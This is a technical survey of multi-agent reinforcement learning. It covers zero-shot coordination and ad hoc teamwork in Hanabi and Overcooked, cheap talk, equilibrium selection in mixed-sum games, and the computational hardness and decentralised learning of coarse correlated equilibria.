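- In zero-shot coordination, separately trained agents meet for the first time and have to cooperate at once. Their designers can agree on a learning algorithm beforehand, but not on the policies it produces. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of self-driving cars from different firms that have to handle new traffic situations together.
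- In ad hoc teamwork, the partners can have any design. They may be people or programs trained with another algorithm, and the agent may have time to learn how they behave.

Some papers use the last two terms interchangeably.

A partner's mistakes also do more harm than an opponent's, so an agent can safely assume perfect play from an opponent but not from a partner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compare two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that assumes perfect play expects to earn 3, and earns 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects to earn 8, but a mistake by its partner leaves both with 1.

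### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1 and earn 1 every time. A second pair probably settles on a different one. If each of the nine is equally likely, agents from different pairs match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. A careful agent paired with a stranger should choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both single out without prior agreement. If both choose it, they earn 0.9. An algorithm that maximises the team's own reward would reject this lever, since every other lever pays more.

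The odd lever is not always the right choice. If it paid less than 1/9, guessing among the other nine would be better.

People often solve such problems with shared associations, for example by choosing the lever on the far left. The economist Thomas Schelling called these obvious choices focal points. Hu and colleagues rule them out by assuming that the players share no labels for the levers.

### Other-Play

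Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest expected return $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[\,J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\,\big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling states, actions and observations that leave the game unchanged. The method draws a symmetry $\phi$ at random, and $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy after that relabelling. In the lever game, the symmetries are all the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers while leaving the tenth in place. If the policy is to choose lever 3, the relabelled partner chooses each of the nine equally often, and the expected reward is 1/9. If the policy is to choose the tenth lever, relabelling doesn't change it, and the reward is 0.9.

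One way to train a neural network to cooperate with unfamiliar partners is to give each agent its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every episode. In the card game Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 relabellings. An agent therefore cannot learn that a hint about red means "play your first card", because its partner may see the same hint as one about blue.

In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) disproved Hu and colleagues' claim that Other-Play is the best learning rule for two designers to agree on if they share no labels. They showed that several incompatible policies can all maximise Other-Play's objective. Suppose two players choose between two identical levers twice, and see the first result before choosing again. If they matched the first time, they can both repeat their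 choice or both switch. Each policy works perfectly if both players follow it, and relabelling the levers does not turn one policy into the other. Separate runs of Other-Play can therefore learn different policies.

Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking step and proved that the resulting method is optimal for the formal problem. But zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that the formal problem does not capture that aim.

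A more practical objection is that someone has to supply the symmetries. They are obvious in Hanabi, but in a simulated kitchen they depend on the layout, and nobody has a list of them for road traffic. Hu and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could search for the symmetries, but their method does not do this.

### Self-play and cross-play in Hanabi

Cross-play measures how well agents from separate training runs cooperate. With $S$ runs of a two-player game, where $\pi_k^1$ and $\pi_k^2$ are the policies that run $k$ produces for the two seats, the cross-play score is

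$$\frac{1}{S(S-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)$$

Hu and colleagues trained 12 networks with each of four methods. The first method was a strong reinforcement learning algorithm for Hanabi. The other three added Other-Play, or an extra task of predicting which cards are playable, or both. Scores are out of 25, and the self-play score is the average over pairs from the same run.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
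|---|---|---|
| **Base method** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **With Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **With the prediction task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **With both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so the failures can't be predicted from them. In one pair of agents trained with the base method, one agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second. Other-Play prevents such codes, but it still allows conventions that treat all colours alike. One agent trained with it used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

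Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a good cross-play score does not guarantee that an agent will play well with people.

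*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) does not need a list of symmetries. The agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them. If that policy is random, a hint about red conveys only which cards are red. Repeating the procedure with the trained policy as the new reference adds one level of conventions at a time. In three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 when paired with a program that imitates people. Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning did better with that program at every level. The method needs a simulator that can replay imagined histories, so it is harder to apply elsewhere.

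### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues studied the same question in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained a PPO agent with this network as its partner.

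Agents trained by self-play, or in a population of other learners, did very well with each other but much worse with a second imitator, which was trained on separate games. In one typical failure, the human is near both a finished soup and a stack of dishes. The most efficient plan is for the human to fetch an onion while the agent serves the soup. The agent acts as if the human will do this and goes for a dish, but the human goes for a dish too. The agent trained with the first imitator did better with the second. It also did better with real people in most kitchens, though by a smaller margin.

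*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a method that needs no data from human games. It first trains 32 agents separately by self-play and saves copies of each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all 96 of these frozen partners, which vary in their conventions because they come from separate runs and in skill because they were saved at different stages.

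Training with partners of varying skill helped a great deal. Paired with an agent trained to imitate humans, the new agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the new agent's training partners had all been fully trained. With a partner that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. In a study with 114 people, agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than those trained through self-play or with a human imitator, and the participants preferred them as partners.

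### What the kitchens really tested

The agents in these studies may have done better because they encountered a wider range of positions in training, which is a simpler explanation than learning to adapt to other people's conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) collected positions that arise when mismatched agents play together, and started training games from them. Each agent still trained only with itself. Cross-play scores rose from 59 to 140 in the Counter Circuit kitchen and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination. Much of the earlier failure was therefore due to unfamiliar positions rather than incompatible conventions. Fictitious Co-Play may have succeeded partly because clumsy training partners also create unusual positions.

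In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent purely by self-play on randomly generated kitchens. In cross-play on the five standard kitchens, which it had never seen, it scored higher than agents that had trained on them, including those from Fictitious Co-Play. The agents trained on the standard kitchens scored nothing in 100 new ones.

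Eighty people then played in two of the standard kitchens. The agent scored higher with them than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, a method that makes the training partner partly random. Participants still rated it above both, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it gives way to people even when their plan is inefficient. If so, the score alone would understate its value as a partner.

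### Kitchens that need conventions

In the original kitchens both cooks see everything, so neither has anything to tell the other. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which only one cook can see the current recipe. In one type, this cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other, for a small penalty. Another type has no button, but both cooks find out whether a delivered dish was correct, so strangers can work out a code during the game. For instance, if an onion on the counter leads to a correct tomato soup, the cooks can keep using an onion to mean tomato.

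No method that Gessler and colleagues tried did well in cross-play, but a different approach did. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write a policy as ordinary computer code. Each model had two hours to test and revise its program by self-play, with instructions to make it work with independently written partners. The finished program then played without further help from the model. The table gives self-play and cross-play scores in the simpler kitchen of each type. Wrong deliveries lose points, so scores can be negative.

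| Method | With button: self-play | With button: cross-play | No button: self-play | No button: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 154 | −55 | 145 | −81 |
| **Other-Play** | 122 | 4 | 121 | −3 |
| **Fictitious Co-Play** | 64 | 46 | 35 | 6 |
| **Code by Claude Fable 5.1** | 134 | 134 | 174 | 172 |

Programs written by models from different companies also worked together. The models may have read about these kitchens in training. However, GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six new layouts, and its programs still beat all the earlier methods in cross-play. The programs also did well in two kitchens that Chirra and colleagues had just invented.

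The programs may not count as independently developed, because language models learn from much the same text and so share many ideas about what a sensible cook would do. These ideas serve as focal points, which Hu and colleagues' version of the problem excludes. This is not a problem if the aim is to work with people, who rely on such ideas too. But Chirra and colleagues did not test the programs with people, so it is not known how closely the models' ideas match people's.

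Other recent methods try to give agents common ground more directly. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) encourages agents to attend to the same conspicuous objects. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), an agent infers its partner's intentions and switches to whichever of several trained responses fits best.

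### Teams that change

Ad hoc teamwork can also involve several agents that a designer controls and several unfamiliar teammates. In *n-agent ad hoc teamwork*, both the number of controlled agents and the identity of their teammates vary from one episode to the next. In *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask how such a team should assign credit.

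A team's value can be split among all the groups its members could form, including each member alone. Suppose agent 1 could earn 2 alone, agent 2 could earn 3 alone, and together they earn 9. The split assigns 2 to agent 1, 3 to agent 2, and the remaining 4 to the pair. If the designer controls only agent 1, the value of internal cooperation is 2, and the other 7 depends at least partly on the outsider. A method that trains only for internal cooperation ignores that 7.

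The Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory, divides each group's contribution equally among its members. Here agent 1 gets $2 + 4/2 = 4$ and agent 2 gets $3 + 4/2 = 5$. Wang and colleagues build three of its defining axioms into the learning algorithm:

- **Efficiency:** the agents' values add up to the team's value.
- **Symmetry:** agents that contribute equally get equal values.
- **Linearity:** if a game is the sum of two others, each agent's value is the sum of its values in those two.

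The algorithms were tested on a pursuit game and several StarCraft battles, with outsiders trained by five other methods. When the outsiders used familiar algorithms but unfamiliar conventions, the version of the main algorithm with all three axioms did best in every task except the largest battle. When the outsiders used algorithms absent from training, the version without Efficiency usually did as well or better. The best set of axioms therefore depends on how unfamiliar the outsiders are.

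The number of possible groups also roughly doubles with each extra agent. The method matches groups to time steps in the game, and the largest battle had more groups than steps, so the researchers had to use an approximation. Team membership stays fixed within each episode, so the method doesn't address agents that join or leave during a task.

### Signals and cheap talk

Agents can also learn to send messages. A message has no built-in meaning, so the sender and receiver must learn a shared code, which is a convention. With ten possible facts and ten possible messages, 3,628,800 different codes work perfectly. If two pairs learn their codes separately and at random, a receiver from one pair will understand a sender from the other one time in ten on average, which is no better than guessing.

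Some signals have a meaning that does not depend on a learned code. The button in *OvercookedV2* always shows the true recipe, but agents trained by self-play prefer a code that carries no penalty, such as placing a certain ingredient on the counter. Other signals resemble what they stand for, as when a person holds up three fingers to ask for three objects. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that networks which process the features of actions and observations together are better at discovering such resemblances, and that the resulting agents can coordinate with people.

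When agents share a reward, the sender has no reason to mislead the receiver, so they only need to agree on a code. When their interests differ, the sender may have a reason to mislead. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that don't directly affect either side's payoff and that the receiver cannot check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed it in 1982 with a model in which the sender knows a number $x$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver chooses a number $y$. The receiver wants $y$ to be as close as possible to $x$, while the sender wants it to be close to $x + b$. For example, $x$ might be the budget a project needs, and $b$ the extra amount its manager would like.

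If $b$ is above zero, the manager cannot convey the exact figure, because a receiver who believed it would give the manager a reason to exaggerate, and so would have to stop believing it. The manager can still send a vaguer message. With $b = 0.1$, the manager can credibly convey whether $x$ is below or above 0.3, and the receiver responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A manager who needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between these responses, so managers who need less prefer the lower response and those who need more prefer the higher one.

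In this model, with losses that grow as the square of the error, an equilibrium with $N$ distinct messages exists only if

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1$$

There can be seven messages when $b = 0.01$ but only two when $b = 0.1$, and the receiver learns nothing when $b$ is 0.25 or more. In a two-player zero-sum game, cheap talk cannot get either player more than the value of the game, because the other player can always ignore it. Negotiation is still useful in Diplomacy because two players often have a common interest in the next move.

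### Who is a fair test partner?

An agent's score with unfamiliar partners depends on which partners the researchers choose. The easiest to obtain are agents from separate runs of the same algorithm, but these usually share the same code too. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sharing code matters by varying implementation details of Other-Play, such as the network type and learning-rate schedule. In the cooperative card game Yokai, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. This supports the usual practice of testing with separate runs, but only for one method in one game, and the researchers excluded the half of their implementations that played poorly even in self-play.

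Partners trained with the same algorithm may also coordinate through conventions that nobody else shares. If every training run happens to produce agents that walk clockwise round the kitchen, cross-play will be excellent, but a person who walks the other way will still get stuck.

Testing agents with people is slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built substitutes for human Hanabi players. They trained networks to imitate the play in over 147,000 human games, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for departing from human habits. Other researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games with these networks but cannot download them, which makes it harder to tailor an agent to the test. In the first two-player results, Off-Belief Learning averaged 21.04 without any human data, while Fictitious Co-Play averaged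 14.01 and Other-Play 13.91.

All the human games came from a website whose players follow the H-group conventions, a published set of rules for interpreting hints. Chirra and colleagues tested agents with these imitators and Will-Hanabi, a program written by Hanabi players that applies the basic H-group rules. They also trained a hybrid, a neural network that learns by self-play but is penalised when its choices differ from those of a program written by GPT-6 Astra. The last two agents in the table had access to a description of the rules, either directly or through that program.

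| Agent | With separate runs of its own method | With the human imitators | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PPO with a strong bonus for randomness** | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| **Off-Belief Learning** | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| **Code by Claude Fable 5.1** | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| **Hybrid** | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Off-Belief Learning does well with the imitators and very poorly with Will-Hanabi, although both are based on the same conventions. One likely reason is that the imitators learned from a variety of players and can adjust to an unexpected move, while Will-Hanabi applies its rules more strictly. Neither is clearly the better stand-in for a person, and Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test their imitators in live games with people.

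*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two AI agents and a group of expert Hanabi players by pairing each with unfamiliar human partners of varying skill. Both agents outscored the experts overall, but the experts scored higher than the agents when the partner was another expert. The groups were small and the margins of error large. If the pattern is real, whether the agents or the experts score higher depends on the choice of partners.

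## Mixed-sum games: which outcome learning should reach

Partners in a cooperative game need a common convention but do not mind which one. In a mixed-sum game, players often care which one they use. Suppose two friends each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert without talking first. Player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky, but both would rather be together than apart.

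| | 2: Bach | 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **1: Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both players choosing Bach is one equilibrium, and both choosing Stravinsky is another. In a third equilibrium, each player picks its own favourite with probability 2/3. The players then make different choices more than half the time, and each earns 2/3 on average.

Unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, the players need to follow the same equilibrium. If player 1 follows the Bach equilibrium and player 2 the Stravinsky one, both earn nothing. The cautious policy that solves a zero-sum game also does badly. Player 1 can guarantee itself 2/3 by choosing Bach one time in three, but it would earn 1 if both players chose Stravinsky. Maximising the total reward, as a cooperative team would, doesn't determine which equilibrium to choose either. The total is 3 at both concerts, but if player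 2's rewards were measured in units half as large, it would be 4 at Bach and 5 at Stravinsky.

If both players see the same coin flip and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, each earns 1.5 on average. This is a correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions in which no player gains by choosing a different action after seeing the one recommended to it. A coarse correlated equilibrium meets a weaker condition, that no player gains by committing to a fixed action before seeing its recommendation.

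Learners can also miss an equilibrium that all of them prefer. Suppose two hunters each earn 4 if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after hares always earns 3, and one who hunts the stag alone earns 0. Both hunters do best in the equilibrium where they hunt the stag together, but hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter joins in more than three times in four. Against a partner who chooses between the two at random, hunting hares earns 3 and hunting the stag earns 2 on average. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists it as the one that noisy independent learners select. Fairly rare lapses by a partner can make a hunter switch from stag to hares, but only a large change in the partner's behaviour would make the hunter switch back.

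### Three extensions of Q-learning

The early attempts to extend Q-learning to mixed-sum games all treat each state as a matrix game, as minimax-Q does, but they differ in the value they assign to that game.

In Hu and Wellman's Nash-Q, each agent keeps a table of Q-values for every agent, which requires it to observe everyone's rewards. It updates agent $i$'s table by

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_i + \gamma\,\mathrm{Nash}_i(s')\,\big]$$

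where $\mathrm{Nash}_i(s')$ is what agent $i$ would earn at a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game that the tables give for state $s'$. In the concert game this value could be 2, 1 or 2/3, and two agents that pick different equilibria will learn inconsistent values.

The convergence proof, in the corrected form Hu and Wellman published in 2003, avoids this with a strong condition. Every matrix game that arises during learning must have an equilibrium that gives all agents their highest possible reward, or one in which no agent is harmed when the others deviate. The learner must also use the same kind of equilibrium throughout. The concert game has neither kind. Nobody can check the condition in advance, because the tables keep changing during learning and may violate it even if the true game satisfies it.

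Littman's Friend-or-Foe-Q (2001) avoids choosing among equilibria. The designer tells the agent whether each other player is a friend or a foe. With a friend, the agent uses the highest value in its own table, assuming the friend will help it get there. With a foe, it uses the minimax value. Learning always converges, but the result is an equilibrium value only if the game has an equilibrium of the matching kind. In the concert game, two agents that treat each other as friends each expect to earn 2, but they go to their own favourite concerts and get 0. If they treat each other as foes, each expects 2/3 and gets that on average.

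Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall proposed correlated-Q in 2003. It uses correlated equilibria, which a linear program can find, and adds a rule for choosing among them. One version maximises the total reward, which leaves a tie between equilibria in the concert game. Another maximises the reward of the worst-off player, which selects the shared coin. In a third, each player selects its own best equilibrium, and the players can again end up at different concerts. Correlated-Q converged in Greenwald and Hall's experiments, but they had no general proof of convergence.

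In 2005, Martin Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman found a problem that affects all such methods. One of their examples has two states. Player 1 decides in one and player 2 in the other, and whoever decides can keep the turn or pass it. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.75. The table, which lists player 1's numbers first, also includes a version with two rewards changed.

| Decision | Original rewards | Altered rewards | Equilibrium Q-values in both |
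|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 4, 4 |
| **Player 1 passes** | 0, 3 | 0.25, 3 | 4, 6 |
| **Player 2 keeps** | 3, 1 | 3.25, 1 | 7, 4 |
| **Player 2 passes** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

In this game, every equilibrium in stationary policies, which use the same probabilities whenever a state recurs, involves randomness. If player 2 always keeps the turn, player 1 should pass. If player 1 always passes, player 2 should pass too, to get another reward of 3. But if player 2 always passes, player 1 should keep the turn. Player 2 should then keep it too, and the cycle starts again.

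In the only stationary equilibrium of the original game, player 1 passes with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. In the altered game, player 2 passes with probability 1/2, but the Q-values are the same. Each player is indifferent between its own two actions, so its Q-values don't determine how often it should choose each one, but the other player's incentives depend on those exact probabilities. So even a learner with perfect Q-values couldn't tell from them which policy to play. Zinkevich and colleagues suggested letting the players rotate through a fixed sequence of policies instead, and proved that repeated sweeps over the states find such a cyclic equilibrium in games of this kind.

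### What PPAD-hardness means

Better learning rules may not help if equilibria are hard to compute even with full knowledge of the game. The evidence that they are hard comes from a puzzle about following a line through a huge network. Each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a short program gives the neighbours of any node. Given one node where a line starts, the task is to find another node where some line starts or ends. One must exist, because a line in a finite network cannot go on forever. But if the nodes have 100-bit names, there may be about $10^{30}$ of them, and nobody knows a method that is always much faster than walking along the line.

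PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into this puzzle. A problem is PPAD-hard if the puzzle can be translated into it, so a fast algorithm for the problem would solve every instance of the puzzle quickly. Most researchers think such an algorithm is unlikely to exist, but nobody has ruled it out.

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is PPAD-hard, even if the permitted error shrinks only polynomially as the game grows. For a small fixed error, Rubinstein (2016) showed in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that finding an approximate equilibrium of a game with $n$ actions per player takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ time, which grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. An older algorithm already runs in about that time.

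Larger errors are easier to achieve with two players than with many. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best known polynomial-time algorithms guarantee that no player can gain more than about 0.31 by deviating in two-player games, or about 0.5 in three-player games. This bound rises with every added player and approaches 1, which any joint strategy achieves. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that the guarantees must worsen in this way, because for every error below 1, there is some number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve it.

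Rubinstein's result and this one depend on the assumption that the line puzzle takes nearly exponential time. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude reported refutations of the older exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. Deng and colleagues point out that the reported algorithms don't contradict the assumption about the line puzzle, because it already allows for time savings of that size.

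### Why correlation does not always help

In a matrix game, coarse correlated equilibria avoid this difficulty. A linear program finds one exactly, and players who minimise regret approach one without central planning. In Markov games, however, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that even an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in stationary policies is PPAD-hard to compute. This holds even for two players who take turns, with a fixed discount factor and a fixed permitted error.

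The game of keeping and passing the turn helps show why. Only one player acts in each state, so there are never two actions to correlate, and a stationary correlated policy works just like two independent ones. The equilibrium conditions are therefore those of a Nash equilibrium, which is hard to find.

This left open whether the hardness came only from taking turns. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) showed that it did not. In the games it studies, both players act in every state and affect the rewards, but only player 1's actions determine the next state. Correlating the players' actions can affect the outcome in these games, and the problem is still PPAD-complete with two actions per player.

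Their proof builds a logic circuit out of states. Player 2 earns a reward for matching player 1's action, so it copies player 1. Player 1's immediate reward depends mainly on what player 2 does, so player 1 chooses its action based on which state it leads to next. Farina and colleagues set the values of these next states so that in equilibrium the action in each state is the correct output of a logic gate whose inputs are the actions in other states. An equilibrium therefore solves the whole circuit, which can encode any line puzzle.

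Both hardness proofs work directly if no player may gain by deviating from any state. If this condition only has to hold on average over the starting states, the version with a fixed error also needs the PCP for PPAD hypothesis, which is that even satisfying most of the gates in such a circuit is PPAD-hard. OpenAI has since announced a proof of this hypothesis in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

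The difficulty comes from requiring recommendations to depend only on the current state. Farina and colleagues note that in games where one player controls the transitions, the players can efficiently learn a coarse correlated equilibrium if they draw one random number at the start and use it to choose their policies for the entire game.

### What learners can reach

Policies that also depend on the time step are easier to compute. An algorithm can start at the last step, where each state is an ordinary matrix game, and find a coarse correlated equilibrium there. It adds the equilibrium's values to the rewards for the step before, then solves that step the same way, and continues back to the first step. A discounted game without a fixed end can be cut off once later rewards hardly matter. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the rewards after step 92 make up only about 1% of the total weight.

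Working backwards requires the transitions and rewards, which learners have to estimate from experience. Early algorithms did so for every joint action. With ten agents and five actions each, that means 9,765,625 joint actions in each state. V-learning, which Chi Jin and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this cost. Each agent estimates only the value of each state to itself and repeats the following steps:

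1. In the current state, draw an action from its own policy and observe its own reward and the next state.
2. Move the value estimate for the current state towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, with a bonus for states it has rarely visited.
3. Adjust its policy for this state with a rule that keeps regret low whatever the other agents do.

The third step deals with non-stationarity, because the regret guarantee does not assume that the other agents' policies stay fixed. In *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games*, Mu, Chen and Jia (2026) give a bound of about $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for a version of V-learning to get within $\varepsilon$ of a coarse correlated equilibrium, where $S$ is the number of states per step, $A$ the largest number of actions any agent has and $H$ the number of steps. For 100 states, five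 actions, ten steps and an error of a tenth of the largest possible return, the bound is 50 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is a lot for such a small game, but the bound is about the same for two agents as for ten.

Mu and colleagues designed their version of V-learning for problems such as electricity pricing, where a household's reward depends on its own consumption and everyone else's total. Once the household knows that total, it can calculate the immediate reward each of its other actions would have brought, so it learns from all of them at once. In smart-grid simulations, households had less to gain by deviating from the resulting policies than from those learned by earlier versions of V-learning.

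To play the equilibrium V-learning finds, the agents have to draw the same random index into their training history and use the policies they had at that point, not their final ones. Their behaviour therefore depends on earlier draws as well as the current state. The SPoCMAR algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues produces policies that depend only on the state and the time step. The number of samples it needs grows linearly with the number of agents, but the agents also need shared random numbers while they learn.

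If the agents can compute exact expected rewards, convergence can be much faster. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) reduced the error after $T$ rounds from order $(\log T)^5/T$ to order $(\log T)/T$. At a million rounds, these expressions are about 0.5 and 0.000014. But the method needs an oracle that gives each agent the expected reward and the distribution of next states for each of its actions, given the others' current policies. Agents that learn only from their own experience would need many episodes to estimate these for a single round.

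The problem is harder for agents that share no random numbers and cannot see each other's policies. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) proved, under the same assumption about the line puzzle, that such agents cannot reach an accurate coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. The paper also gives an algorithm that reaches one more slowly. In a game with $H$ steps, its error falls as $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$ after $T$ episodes. Halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many episodes in a one-step game and about 1,300 times as many in a ten-step game.

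### Markov potential games

Independent learners do much better in a Markov potential game. Let $V_i$ be agent $i$'s expected return from a given starting state. The game has a potential $\Phi$ if

$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

for every agent, every change of its policy and every starting state. As in a matrix game with a potential, an agent that raises its own return also raises $\Phi$. If all agents adjust at once in small steps, together they climb $\Phi$ as a single learner would. In 2022, Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues proved that agents who do this converge to a Nash equilibrium. With exact gradients, the number of updates needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many.

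But a potential does not determine which equilibrium to choose. In the concert game, the potential is 2 when the players go to the same concert, 1 when each goes to its own favourite and 0 when each goes to the other's favourite. Meeting at either concert therefore maximises the potential.

If both players start by choosing at random and follow their exact gradients, each shifts towards its own favourite until it chooses that concert with probability 2/3. They stop there, at the worst of the three equilibria. The potential rises from 1.25 to 1.33, but each player's reward falls from 0.75 to 0.67. In practice, random variation in the samples would eventually push them both towards one of the concerts, so luck would decide which player gets its favourite.

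### Is a coarse correlated equilibrium worth reaching?

Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the wider concept doesn't rule out the bad ones. In the concert game, it allows the equilibrium in which each player earns 2/3, although each would earn at least 1 if both went to the same concert.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can also include plainly wasteful behaviour. Suppose that each player can throw away 0.4 of its reward. This is strictly dominated, because keeping the reward is better whatever the other player does. Now suppose that the shared coin picks a concert, and the recommendation to both players is to go there and throw away 0.4. Each earns $1.5 - 0.4 = 1.1$ on average. A player that rejects the recommendation in advance can keep its full reward, but it then meets the other only half the time and earns at most 1 on average. Neither player gains by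 rejecting the recommendation in advance, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

A correlated equilibrium rules this out, because a player who knows which concert to attend can go there and keep the 0.4. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* warns that self-play with low regret is often said to reach correlated equilibria when it reaches only coarse ones. Common learning rules do avoid this waste. Under multiplicative weights with full feedback, for example, throwing the money away earns 0.4 less than keeping it in every round, so its probability shrinks towards zero. But low regret alone does not ensure this.

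The coin must also be shared. If each player tosses their own coin, they meet only half the time and earn 0.75 each on average. Player 1 would then do better by always choosing Bach, which earns 1 on average. So a joint policy that was an equilibrium during training can stop being one when the agents act without a shared signal.

It also matters when players receive the signal. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) adds an earlier step to the concert game in which player 1 can take 1.25 and leave. Player 1 should stay, since the shared coin is worth 1.5 on average. But if player 1 receives its whole policy at the start, it knows which concert the coin chose. If the coin chose Stravinsky, staying is worth only 1, so player 1 leaves. The same could happen if a traffic coordinator sent self-driving cars their complete routes before they set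 off, because each car could look ahead before deciding whether to comply.

Their solution uses correlated equilibria in which a player expects the same reward whatever action it is told to take. In the concert game, the players could both go to Bach one third of the time, both go to Stravinsky one third of the time, and each go to its own favourite one third of the time. A player told to go to its favourite finds the other there half the time and earns 1 on average. A player told to go to the other concert always finds the other player there and also earns 1. This is the most that such a scheme can give both players equally, so making the recommendations safe to reveal lowers each player's average reward by 0.5.

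To find these equilibria, Anagnostides and colleagues try a grid of possible rewards for each player and solve a linear program for each combination. The running time is polynomial for a fixed number of players but grows exponentially with the number of players.

### What decentralised learners converge to

Standard deep-learning methods use no coordinator and no shared index, so the hardness results suggest that they will not generally find the equilibria above. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked what such learners reach instead. In a matrix game, a player can work out from the other players' past actions what a different action would have earned. But the record of play in a Markov game does not determine what would have happened under a different policy, because that policy would have led to different states and given everyone else different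 data to learn from.

They therefore use a narrower test, applied to the record of all the policies that the agents used during training and the states they visited. The test is whether a player in any state would gain on average by replacing its current action with some fixed action, after which everyone returns to the policies of that moment. If no player would gain in any state, the record is a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium.

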